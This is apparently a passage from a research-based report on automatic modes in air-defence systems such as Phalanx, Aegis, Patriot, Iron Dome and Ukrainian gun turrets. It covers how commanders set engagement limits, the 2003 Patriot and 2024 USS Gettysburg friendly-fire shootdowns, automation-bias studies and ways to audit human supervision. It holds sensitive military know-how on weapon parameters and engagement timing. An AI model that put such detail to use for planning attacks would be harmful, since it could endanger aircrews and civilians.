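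Developers often describe these programs as advisers. A review by DST Group, an Australian defence research organisation, proposes an aid that would give operators a threat ranking to consider alongside their own. *A tri-objective, dynamic weapon assignment model for surface-based air defence* (Lötter and van Vuuren, 2016) likewise assumes that a fire control officer works with the software. Palmas expects an operator to approve or change the learned program's suggestions, but no operators took part in the simulations. The fastest simulated drones could reach a protected zone in a little over three seconds, so an operator could not have approved the choices for four weapons one by one.

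An operator could still check a short summary of the plan in 20 seconds. It could list the places left undefended, the targets whose identity is most doubtful and the number of interceptors that would remain. The operator might also choose between two plans, for example one that uses 30 interceptors and lets four drones through on average, and one that uses 45 and lets two through.

Other software can check the arithmetic. A computer can add up the expected damage from a given plan almost instantly, and methods like those of Ahuja and colleagues can calculate a limit that no plan could beat. If the proposed plan is within 2% of that limit, the operator needn't look for a better one. But the check uses the same values and kill probabilities as the plan, so it cannot show that the hospital is empty or that a track is an airliner.

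Plans also change as drones turn and shots miss. If the software recalculates every two seconds, an operator who spends ten seconds reading a plan approves one that is five versions old. The crew could lock in the shots due in the next 30 seconds and let the software revise the rest, but the defence would then react more slowly to a drone that suddenly turned towards the city.

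## Choosing an automatic mode and setting its limits

A crew that cannot approve shots as fast as the plan changes can switch to an automatic mode. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) reports that Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot all have one. In this mode, the commander approves a category of targets before any appear, setting limits in advance instead of judging each shot.

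### What the automatic modes do

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, covers most of the systems in the table. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares Aegis and Patriot in more detail. Iron Dome is Israel's defence against short-range rockets, and Trophy is an Israeli system that protects tanks. The times are rough estimates based on typical speeds and ranges.

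| System | Targets | Time available | What triggers fire | Person's role | How a person stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx on ships | Missiles and aircraft that get past other defences | About 7 seconds | An object on course for the ship, within set speed limits | Turns the mode on and watches | Orders "hold fire" at the console |
| Land-based Phalanx (C-RAM) | Rockets, shells and mortar bombs | Seconds | Similar tests, inside zones clear of known flight paths | Turns the mode on and watches | Orders "hold fire" |
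| Aegis in "Auto-Special" | Anti-ship cruise missiles | About 80 seconds | A track that meets the crew's parameters | Enters the parameters and watches | Halts the engagement |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Mainly ballistic missiles | A minute or two | A track that the software classifies as a threat | Turns the mode on and watches | Halts the engagement or aborts the missile in flight |
| Iron Dome | Rockets | 15 to 90 seconds | A forecast impact in a protected area | Approves launches or watches, depending on the mode | Refuses or aborts the launch |
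| Trophy | Anti-tank missiles and rockets | Often under a second | A projectile on course for the vehicle | Turns the system on beforehand | Switches the system off |

Phalanx checks whether an object is approaching, whether its path leads to the ship, and whether its speed is within a range the crew can adjust. These tests don't show who owns the object, and guns of this kind rarely have IFF, so a friendly jet flying straight at the ship could pass all three. In manual mode, the computer only recommends firing, and an operator fires the gun.

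The Phalanx gun holds 1,550 rounds and fires up to 4,500 a minute, according to the manufacturer's brochure, General Dynamics OTS's *Phalanx Close In Weapon System* (2024). At that rate, it empties in about 21 seconds. If the limits were loose enough to include harmless objects, the gun would waste some of that time firing at them.

The land version engages only incoming projectiles, while the ship version can also engage fast boats. SIPRI attributes the difference mainly to the greater risk of hitting the wrong thing on land. Crews of deployed air-defence systems generally load the flight paths of civil and friendly aircraft into the software, which uses them to work out zones where it is safe to fire.

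The US Navy built Aegis to deal with many anti-ship missiles arriving almost at once, as Rear Admiral Tom Druggan recounted in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*. Crews set how it reacts automatically by entering rules, which the Navy calls doctrine. An identification doctrine labels tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile from their location, speed, course and IFF reply. A "drop-track" doctrine clears probable false tracks, such as those caused by rain, from the display, but it could also hide a slow drone if its criteria are too broad.

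Two other Aegis doctrines control firing. Under "Auto SM", the software identifies threatening tracks, but a person has to order each shot. Under "Auto-Special", the ship fires automatically at tracks that meet the crew's parameters. SIPRI reports that the Navy reserves full automatic operation for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

Patriot has separate settings for identification and firing, and each can be automatic. If a crew identifies tracks by hand but leaves firing on automatic, labelling a track hostile can amount to ordering the shot. If both are automatic, the system can go from detection to launch without anyone making a decision.

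*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost nothing harmless flies there, and in a nuclear war the government would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. The same logic was carried over to Patriot, which operates in the crowded lower sky, and operators had few points at which they could influence an engagement. Hawley, who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years as a US Army psychologist, considers this level of automation necessary against ballistic missiles but too unreliable against aircraft, which are harder to classify.

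The Army's advice on Patriot's automatic mode changed as the system's targets changed. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised crews not to use the mode. Crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991, and by 2002 it was the default. During the 2003 Iraq war, after Patriot had shot down a British jet, commanders left the mode on but kept the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready. This gave them a chance to check each track again, but because the automatic mode was still on, a routine order to ready the launchers became in effect an order to fire.

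Trophy belongs to a family of vehicle protection systems that react too fast for anyone to authorise or supervise a shot. According to figures that SIPRI cites, a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the attacker fires from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile fired from within 10 metres. The crew can switch the system off but cannot stop an interception that has begun, so the term "operator-supervised" describes it poorly. On an uncrewed vehicle, Trophy reportedly shuts down if the vehicle loses contact with its operator.

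Many vehicle protection systems use explosive rounds, which can injure nearby soldiers or civilians. SIPRI found no reports of civilian casualties from Trophy in the 2014 Gaza war, but these systems had seen little combat by then. When infantry are walking beside a tank, the commander's main choice is whether to have the system on.

### Why the oldest modes are the narrowest

Automatic air defence was developed to counter attacks that left no time for discussion. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces the American effort to the Japanese suicide attacks off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the fear of atomic bombers. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) explains that Phalanx, in production since 1978, was built for the same reason.

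Short range also keeps innocent aircraft out of reach. A gun that reaches 2 km covers about 13 square kilometres, while a missile that reaches 100 km covers about 31,400. If civil aircraft were spread evenly over the area, the missile would have 2,500 times as many within reach. In terms of the earlier classifier example, the gun's *N* is very small, so even a crude test produces few false alarms. An object flying at a warship at 300 metres per second and due to hit it within seven seconds is also very unlikely to be harmless.

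These conditions help explain why automatic guns have attracted relatively little opposition. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation critical of autonomous weapons, says in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that Phalanx and its Dutch counterpart, Goalkeeper, raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than later systems. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots observes in *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022) that automatic targeting began mostly at sea and in the air, where there is less to confuse it.

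The old limits are harder to justify against slow drones. A minimum speed of 150 m/s would exclude light aircraft and most helicopters, but it would also exclude a Shahed flying at 50 m/s. If the crew lowers the minimum to 40 m/s, the gun can engage the Shahed, but speed no longer distinguishes the drone from a light aircraft. The manufacturer now also lists helicopters, small aircraft and fast boats among Phalanx's targets, and many innocent craft are more like these than like an anti-ship missile.

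### Iron Dome's forecast of the impact point

After its motor burns out, an unguided rocket follows a path set by its speed and direction, gravity and the air. Radar can therefore forecast where it will land. Without air resistance, the distance it travels over level ground is

range = *v*² × sin(2θ) ÷ *g*

where *v* is its launch speed, θ its launch angle and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 m/s². A rocket fired at 300 m/s and 45 degrees would travel about 9.2 km. An error of 1% in the measured speed shifts the forecast by 2%, or about 180 metres. Real software has to allow for air resistance, and the forecast improves as the radar follows the rocket for longer.

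Iron Dome compares the rocket's predicted impact point with a map of protected areas to determine whether to intercept it. Suppose 30 of 100 rockets are heading for protected areas and the defence fires two interceptors at each of those 30. It then uses 60 interceptors instead of 200, and launchers that 100 rockets might have saturated have to deal with only 30.

The officials who draw the map decide which places are worth defending. A field may count as open ground even when people are working in it, and a settlement that is missing from the map gets no protection. The officials also choose a safety margin. For a round town with a radius of 2 km, widening the margin from 200 to 500 metres enlarges the protected area by 29%, so the town needs 29% more interceptors if the rockets fall evenly.

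This filter works even when a person approves every launch, because the operator does not have to consider the rockets it has ruled out. A wrong forecast or an outdated map can therefore let a rocket hit a house without anyone deciding not to intercept it. The method is much less useful against drones and cruise missiles, because they can change course until the last moment.

### Choosing the limits

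A commander who turns on an automatic mode has to settle several limits, although not every system offers all of them.

| Setting | Reason to tighten it | Reason to loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Target class | Few innocent objects move like a ballistic missile | Drones outside the mode may arrive too fast for approval |
| Sector | Civil and friendly aircraft can use the other directions | Drones and cruise missiles can fly round to another side |
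| Height | A low ceiling excludes airliners in normal flight | Some drones fly at 3,000 metres |
| Speed | A high minimum excludes light aircraft | It also excludes propeller-driven drones |
| Weapon type | Guns reach only what is already close | Longer range gives time for a second shot |
| Hold-fire zones | They protect airways, friendly routes and people below | Attackers can fly through them |
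| Duration | The mode ends before conditions change much | It may lapse in the middle of a raid |

Several modest limits can together exclude most innocent aircraft. Suppose there are 200, spread evenly in all directions. A 120-degree sector leaves about 67. If a height limit excludes 90% of those and a speed limit excludes half of the rest, about three remain. The number could be higher, because the limits exclude some of the same aircraft. Light aircraft tend to be both low and slow, so a height limit that excludes airliners leaves the aircraft that most resemble drones.

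The commander must also decide what happens when the mode lapses. Reverting to human-authorised fire keeps some defence going if a raid outlasts the timer, while stopping all fire is safer if nobody is at the console. A tired crew may renew the timer without checking whether anything has changed. Events such as the reopening of an airport or the loss of contact with the radar that supplies identities can also end the mode.

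How tight the limits should be depends on what the defence might hit by mistake. Suppose a looser speed limit would stop five more drones a night, each of which would otherwise kill 0.2 people on average, saving one life a night. If the looser limit also adds a 5% chance each night of shooting down a light aircraft with four people on board, the expected loss is 0.2 lives, so the looser limit is better. If the aircraft is an airliner carrying 150 people, the expected loss is 7.5 lives, and the tighter limit is clearly better. A government may also consider it worse to kill people with its own missile than to fail to stop an enemy drone, which would favour tighter limits in both cases.

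### A base with airliners 60 km away

Consider an air base in open country. Thirty slow drones and six cruise missiles are approaching from the east, and the commander expects ballistic missiles too. Airliners pass at 10,000 metres along an airway 60 km to the north. The base has guns that reach 2 km, four short-range missile launchers that reach 15 km, and a Patriot battery. These settings would suit each weapon differently:

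| Weapon | Fires by itself at | Needs approval for |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Tracks faster than 1,000 m/s on course for the base | Everything slower |
| Short-range missiles | Tracks from the east below 300 metres, at 150 to 300 m/s | Slow drones and anything from another direction |
| Guns | Anything that approaches within 2 km and below 500 metres | Anything in the base's helicopter corridor |

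Patriot can reach aircraft beyond the airway, so the airliners need more protection than distance. They fly at about 250 m/s, much slower than ballistic missiles, so a speed limit can exclude them from automatic fire. Patriot crews can limit automatic fire to ballistic missiles, as some did in the 2003 Iraq war, but a speed limit does not help if the track is false. In that war, an interceptor launched at a nonexistent ballistic missile hit an American jet. The commander therefore also forbids interceptions within 20 km of the airway. This barely weakens the base's defense, because Patriot would intercept a missile aimed at the base much closer to the base.

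The cruise missiles fly at 230 m/s and cross the launchers' 15 km range in 65 seconds. With the engagement times used earlier, each launcher has time to fire once if a person approves every shot and twice if not. At a kill probability of 0.8, 2.8 missiles get through on average with approval and about 0.4 without it.

But the commander may not need the automatic mode to get that improvement. If the radar first sees the missiles 42 km away, the crew has almost two minutes to approve the whole group before it comes into range, and the launchers can still fire twice. If hills hide the missiles until they are 18 km away, the crew has only 13 seconds, and the case for automatic fire is much stronger. A radar on higher ground could therefore reduce how much the base has to automate.

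The slow drones take five minutes to cross the same 15 km, so a person can approve firing on them as a group. The gunners have 40 seconds to stop any that get within 2 km, and several may arrive together, so the guns are in automatic mode.

An airliner that left the airway and flew straight towards the base would take three minutes to come within the launchers' range. Even if it made an emergency landing at the base, it would approach from a direction in which the launchers don't fire automatically, but on its final approach it would be within the guns' limits for automatic fire. The commander can prevent the guns from firing on it automatically by making both guns and launchers revert to human authorisation whenever a civil aircraft comes within 30 km. From there, an airliner at full cruising speed would need a minute to reach the launchers' range and almost two to reach the guns'. The weapons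 should not shut down completely, because an attacker can fake a civil transponder signal.

A single loose rule could instead let every weapon fire at anything within 100 km that the software marks hostile. If 20 airliners an hour use the airway and the software wrongly marks 0.5% of them as hostile, the weapons will fire at an airliner about once every ten hours, and some raids on Ukraine last longer than that.

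### Gun turrets, lasers and microwave weapons

Ukraine has begun to use automatic guns against the drones that older limits exclude. Sky Sentinel, a turret with a heavy machine gun, was still in early combat tests in May 2025. By October 2026, more than 12 were defending Kyiv and another eight were due in the surrounding region, according to UNITED24 (2026), the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform. Radar gives the turret a direction and a camera finds the drone. Software then tracks it, works out its speed and path, and aims ahead of it, as UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones* describes.

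Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones* reports that Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for the Ukrainian Air Force, at first doubted such turrets could hit jet drones, but said the results had convinced him. He also stressed the turrets' short range. If the gun reaches 1 km, a jet drone flying at 100 m/s is within range for ten seconds, and an operator who takes five seconds to approve the shot uses half of that time.

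A turret costs about $150,000, and its developers think a city needs 10 to 30. Thirty turrets would cost about $4.5 million, slightly more than one Patriot interceptor, but could not stop a ballistic missile.

Whether a person has to approve each burst is less clear. *Sky Sentinel* (Serowik, 2026), a paper by a US Army colonel, describes a turret that autonomously detects, tracks and engages drones. UNITED24 Media says the operator monitors the system while the turret aims. Both descriptions suggest operator-supervised engagement, but an operator who monitors the aiming might still give the order to fire. The requirement is clearer for the older systems. Phalanx in manual mode, Aegis under "Auto SM" and Patriot in semi-automatic mode all need a person to order the shot.

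Ukrainian forces are also putting guns on moving platforms. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Puts AI-Guided Machine-Gun Turret on Helicopter to Hunt Russian Shaheds* describes Khyzhak, a remotely operated gun that uses AI to track its target. *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026) reports a Ukrainian brigade's claim that its armed ground robot shot down a jet drone on 23 November 2026. A fixed turret can have permanent hold-fire arcs that keep its bullets away from nearby buildings. On a helicopter or a robot, software or the operator has to work out those arcs again whenever the gun moves.

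Lasers have reached combat more recently. The Ukrainian company Carmine Sky put its 4-kilowatt Blysk laser on duty in Kyiv in early November 2026, and by late November it had reportedly destroyed a jet-powered Geran drone. Militarnyi's *Private Air Defense Shoots Down Jet-Powered Geran Drone Using Ukrainian Laser* (2026) also describes the 3-kilowatt Tryzub-3000, which uses radar and AI to find and follow small, fast targets. At least seven Ukrainian teams are developing laser weapons, which remain experimental. Automatic tracking does not show whether a person must approve each shot, so neither laser can be counted as fully automatic on this evidence.

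The manufacturer of Blysk says the laser needs several seconds to burn through a Shahed. Suppose a laser has a range of 2 km and needs five seconds to burn through each drone and two to turn to the next. It can engage five slow drones before the last ones arrive. If the laser waits five seconds for an operator to approve each shot, it can engage only three. As with other weapons, approving the next shot during the current burn avoids most of that loss. The operator can also abort a laser shot by cutting the beam during the burn, but cannot stop a bullet after firing it. A laser's hold-fire zones have to extend well beyond its target because a beam that misses can still dazzle a pilot far behind it.

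Microwave weapons disable electronics and can affect many drones at once. In an August 2025 demonstration, the American company Epirus disabled 49 small drones with a single pulse. An operator who approves a pulse approves its effect on everything vulnerable within the beam, even if the display marks only one drone as the target. The hold-fire zones must therefore protect the defenders' own interceptor drones, which may be only metres from the drones they are chasing.

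## Supervising a system that fires by itself

An operator can cut off a laser beam mid-shot, but only after realising that it is on the wrong aircraft. In any automatic mode, the supervisor has to notice that something looks wrong, work out what it is, decide to intervene and give the order before it is too late to stop the shot. If there is no time for these steps, or if nothing the supervisor can see would reveal the error, the supervisor has no veto in practice.

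### A time budget for the veto

The time a supervisor has to spare is

margin = time until the shot is beyond recall − (time to notice + understand + decide + act)

The crew's time to intervene starts when the display first shows what the system is about to engage. For a gun, it ends when the burst leaves the barrel. Patriot allows longer, because its crew can abort a missile in flight. Suppose a crew takes three seconds to notice, ten to understand, three to decide and two to give the order, or 18 seconds in total. These times are illustrative, and a tired crew would probably need longer.

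| Situation | Time available | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx against an anti-ship missile | about 7 s | −11 s |
| Gun turret against a jet drone | about 10 s | −8 s |
| Patriot crew facing a suspected missile in 2003 | about 60 s | 42 s |
| Aegis against a cruise missile | about 80 s | 62 s |

A person's real influence over the two guns ends once they set the limits and turn the mode on. The Patriot crew seems to have plenty of time if the answer is on the console, and the ten seconds allowed for understanding are based on that case. If the supervisor has to ask another unit and the reply takes a minute, the total rises to 68 seconds and the veto comes too late.

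A raid also divides the supervisor's attention. Two automatic weapons that each need 25 seconds per engagement together start a new one every 12.5 seconds on average. A supervisor who takes 18 seconds to check each engagement and never pauses can check about 70% of them. With four weapons, the share falls to 35%.

Even with enough time, supervisors miss errors. If they notice 60% of the system's errors, correctly understand 80% of those and act in time on 90% of the errors they understand, they stop 43% of the wrong shots. In the earlier war-night example, the classifier marked 294 attackers and one innocent aircraft as hostile. A supervisor who also wrongly vetoed 2% of the correct engagements would prevent the system from firing at about six attackers and have a 43% chance of saving the innocent aircraft. On the peacetime day, the same supervisor would save about 11 of the 25 innocent aircraft,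 but the weapon would still fire at the other 14, so supervision of this quality cannot make up for using automatic mode when it should be off.

### The Patriot accidents of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets, killing three airmen, and an American pilot fired on a third battery's radar.

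The first jet was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. As it began to descend, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew got no IFF reply and fired, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence.

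The inquiry listed many contributory factors. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault that the airmen did not know about, probably a loss of power. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could contact its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

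The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on recognising false alarms. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

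On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, as Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported from CENTCOM. The pilot had mistaken the battery for an Iraqi one. Other pilots had already been making violent turns and calling radar planes to get Patriots to break their lock, according to an account quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the battery's crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the system on automatic, which would mean nobody was supervising it. The official findings made public do not support this claim.

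The last accident, on 2 April, killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to its carrier. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), CENTCOM found that one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was aimed at the battery itself. Each report made the other units more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles to be fired.

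Hawley describes the cause differently. In his account, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at the command centre told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found the F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent missile.

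Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing*, a study of software's role in military accidents, that Patriot radars operating close together could produce such false tracks when they followed the same aircraft. The second battery's report may therefore have repeated the first one's error instead of independently confirming the track. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, concluding that he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and CENTCOM announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

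### What the investigators wanted changed

Defense Science Board (2005), the published summary of a Pentagon advisory committee's review, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile. The system's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for airspace full of friendly aircraft.

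Patriot's friendly-fire rate depends on what one counts. Ding gives three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%, but this includes the F-16, which Patriot did not fire at. Hawley counts two engagements out of 11 that hit friendly aircraft, or about 18%. Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties or so. A crew could therefore go through the whole war without seeing an error, even though nearly one in five engagements was an error.

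The committee found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that batteries had too little information from other radars. It called for more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to make that possible.

Ding doubts that better operators alone would have prevented the accidents, since they had little time or information with which to override the computer. He blames a development process that let soldiers try the system only after it was too late to change its basic design. Tests had already shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had neither corrected this nor taught crews about it. The disagreement is partly about timing, because more operator control helps during an engagement only if the system was designed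 beforehand to give the operator something to check.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, forbade the batteries to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get permission, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction would have done.

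### Why monitoring is harder than operating

The Army asked Hawley's laboratory to find out what had gone wrong with its crews. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence school, described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A supervisor who has watched the system work correctly for hours has to work out during that minute what it was just doing, which someone operating it by hand would already know. Hawley notes that people are slower both to detect a problem and to take back control after a long time without operating the system themselves.

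Automation bias is excessive reliance on an automated aid. It can lead people to miss a problem the aid does not report, or to follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested both errors with students in a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer that monitored the instruments and gave advice, while others had only the instruments. When the computer failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When it gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although they had been told the instruments contradicting it were completely reliable.

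An aid that is nearly always right can make this worse. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people steered and managed fuel in a flight simulator while an automated system watched the engines. They caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low reliability. People who only had to monitor the engines caught nearly all the failures, so other duties were an important part of the problem. The participants were not missile crews under attack, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often a Patriot crew would miss an error, but the tendency matches what investigators found in 2003.

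Hawley argues that more automation requires more training, contrary to a common assumption, because a supervisor has to understand how the software reaches its conclusions and recognise the rare cases in which it fails. After the 1991 Gulf War, however, the Army gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Training consisted largely of fixed drills, so crews became as bad at handling unusual situations as the software. Hawley considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automatic in practice.

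The Army later added checks before firing and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short, that soldiers left these jobs before becoming proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. He also warned that operators who trust the automation too little can cause the defence to fail in a saturation attack.

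### Friendly fire with a person deciding

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles over the Red Sea at Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman after strikes in Yemen. The crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles. The first jet's two airmen ejected just before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The Navy has published its completed investigation with many passages blacked out.

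Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators held the captain chiefly responsible and called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that the crew had relied too much on the ship's technology. IFF and the Link 16 data link had both been failing intermittently for weeks. The people on duty did not know that IFF was down, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and their system listed the two jets as "unknown".

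Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that an officer on the strike group's staff then saw friendly markings on what the group had taken for a missile, and somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The two launches were about a minute apart, but the staff officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), the investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot and that people across the group had enough time and information to prevent the accident.

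U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident to insufficient joint training and the crew's failure to challenge the decision to fire. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the accident with the group whose air defence it was directing. The Navy also found that the IFF fault affected other ships, and has spent more than $55 million correcting defects in Aegis. So although a person decided to fire, some of the causes were the same as in the Patriot accidents.

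Less is certain about the three American F-15Es that went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six airmen ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake and that Kuwait had acknowledged this. Two days later, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) described a Wall Street Journal report that cited three unnamed people familiar with early reports and blamed a Kuwaiti fighter instead. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* said one pilot may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones.

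*Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports that Iranian pilots said on state television in June that their own raid into Kuwait had caused the confusion, though they had an obvious interest in claiming the credit. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the US Congressional Research Service lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses. This supports the official account that the shots were a mistake but does not settle who fired them. If the reports about the Kuwaiti pilot are right, having a person decide on each shot did not help, because the same person made the same mistake three times.

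Another case is still under investigation. An American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 after what a preliminary CENTCOM statement called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The incident followed drone and missile attacks on ships and American forces. CENTCOM has not said whether anything hit the F-16 or how much of the targeting was automated.

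### Has air defence lowered the standard of human control?

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts examined 28 air-defence systems and several accidents, including the Patriot shootdowns. They found that operators often did not understand how the software chose targets, did not know enough about the situation to question it, or had no time to think. They argue that armed forces came to treat this minimal role as normal over decades. They worry that governments will accept the same role in other autonomous weapons, because a person at a console seems to satisfy the demand for human control.

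Hawley's experience supports part of this. American policy had long required "positive human control" of such systems without clearly defining it, and he found that people thought little more than "a warm body" at the console satisfied the requirement.

Supporters reply that these systems save lives and have a long record. The 2003 war is a strong example, since Patriot crews engaged nine missiles without any damage to the places they were defending. A failed interception can also lead to more deaths than both Patriot shootdowns combined. In 1991, a software timing error kept a Patriot battery from stopping a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia.

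This reply justifies a fast automatic defence against ballistic missiles, but it does not show that the system's supervisors could have stopped a wrong shot. A system can have a good record because its targets are easy to distinguish, even if nobody is supervising it effectively. The record may also omit narrow escapes. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriot's automatic mode nearly caused friendly-fire accidents in the 1991 Gulf War, and says the Army came out of the war trusting the system more than was warranted.

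Bode and Watts provide stronger evidence about how air-defence crews work than about what governments will accept for other weapons. A government could accept a nominal human veto for a gun that fires only at fast objects close to a warship, but not for a weapon that seeks out and attacks vehicles. It would then have to admit that the veto is nominal and base its approval of the gun on the limits set beforehand.

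### Testing whether supervision is real

The veto rate, the share of proposed engagements that supervisors stop, means little by itself. If supervisors stopped none of 1,000 engagements, the system may have made no mistakes, or the supervisors may have missed every mistake it made. To find out, a reviewer needs to replay the recordings with better information about what each track was. If five of the 1,000 were friendly aircraft, supervision failed five times. The reviewer should also count the attackers that supervisors wrongly spared.

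Real errors are rare, so drills have to supply more of them. The planted errors could reproduce known accidents:

- a returning jet with a dead transponder, descending towards the battery
- a false missile track that a second radar seems to confirm
- an IFF failure with no warning on the display

Crews should do these drills in a simulator or with the launchers disconnected. The drills also need hostile tracks that look odd, or a crew could pass just by vetoing everything unusual. If every tenth track is an error, crews will be far more alert than on an ordinary night, so some drills should contain only one error in several hours, or none.

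A few successes are weak evidence that a crew will reliably catch errors. If a crew catches all 30 planted errors, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. It would have to catch about 300 in a row to show that the rate is below 1%. The reviewer should also time each veto, because a veto at 25 seconds fails if the missile can't be recalled after 20.

A crew that can supervise five tracks may be unable to supervise fifty, so the reviewer can judge workload by comparing the number of engagements per minute with the time a supervisor needs for each. The reviewer can also ask what other duties the supervisor has and how long the shift lasts.

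Reviewers can make these comparisons from logs that record both what the system did and what the operator's screen displayed. The logs should include each change of identity, every equipment fault, the automatic mode's settings, and when the operator opened a track's details and ordered a stop. If a crew says it checked every engagement but the log shows that nobody opened the details of most tracks, the reviewer has found a nominal veto without waiting for an accident.

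## How Ukraine's interceptor drones find and hit their targets

The crew of an interceptor drone has more time to call off an attack than the crew of a gun, because the drone may fly for several minutes before it reaches its target, while a burst from a Phalanx gun ends in seconds. In most of Ukraine's interceptions so far, a pilot has steered the drone the whole way. Ukrainian companies are now automating more of the flight, mainly because the country has more drones than skilled pilots.

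### One interception, from radar to impact

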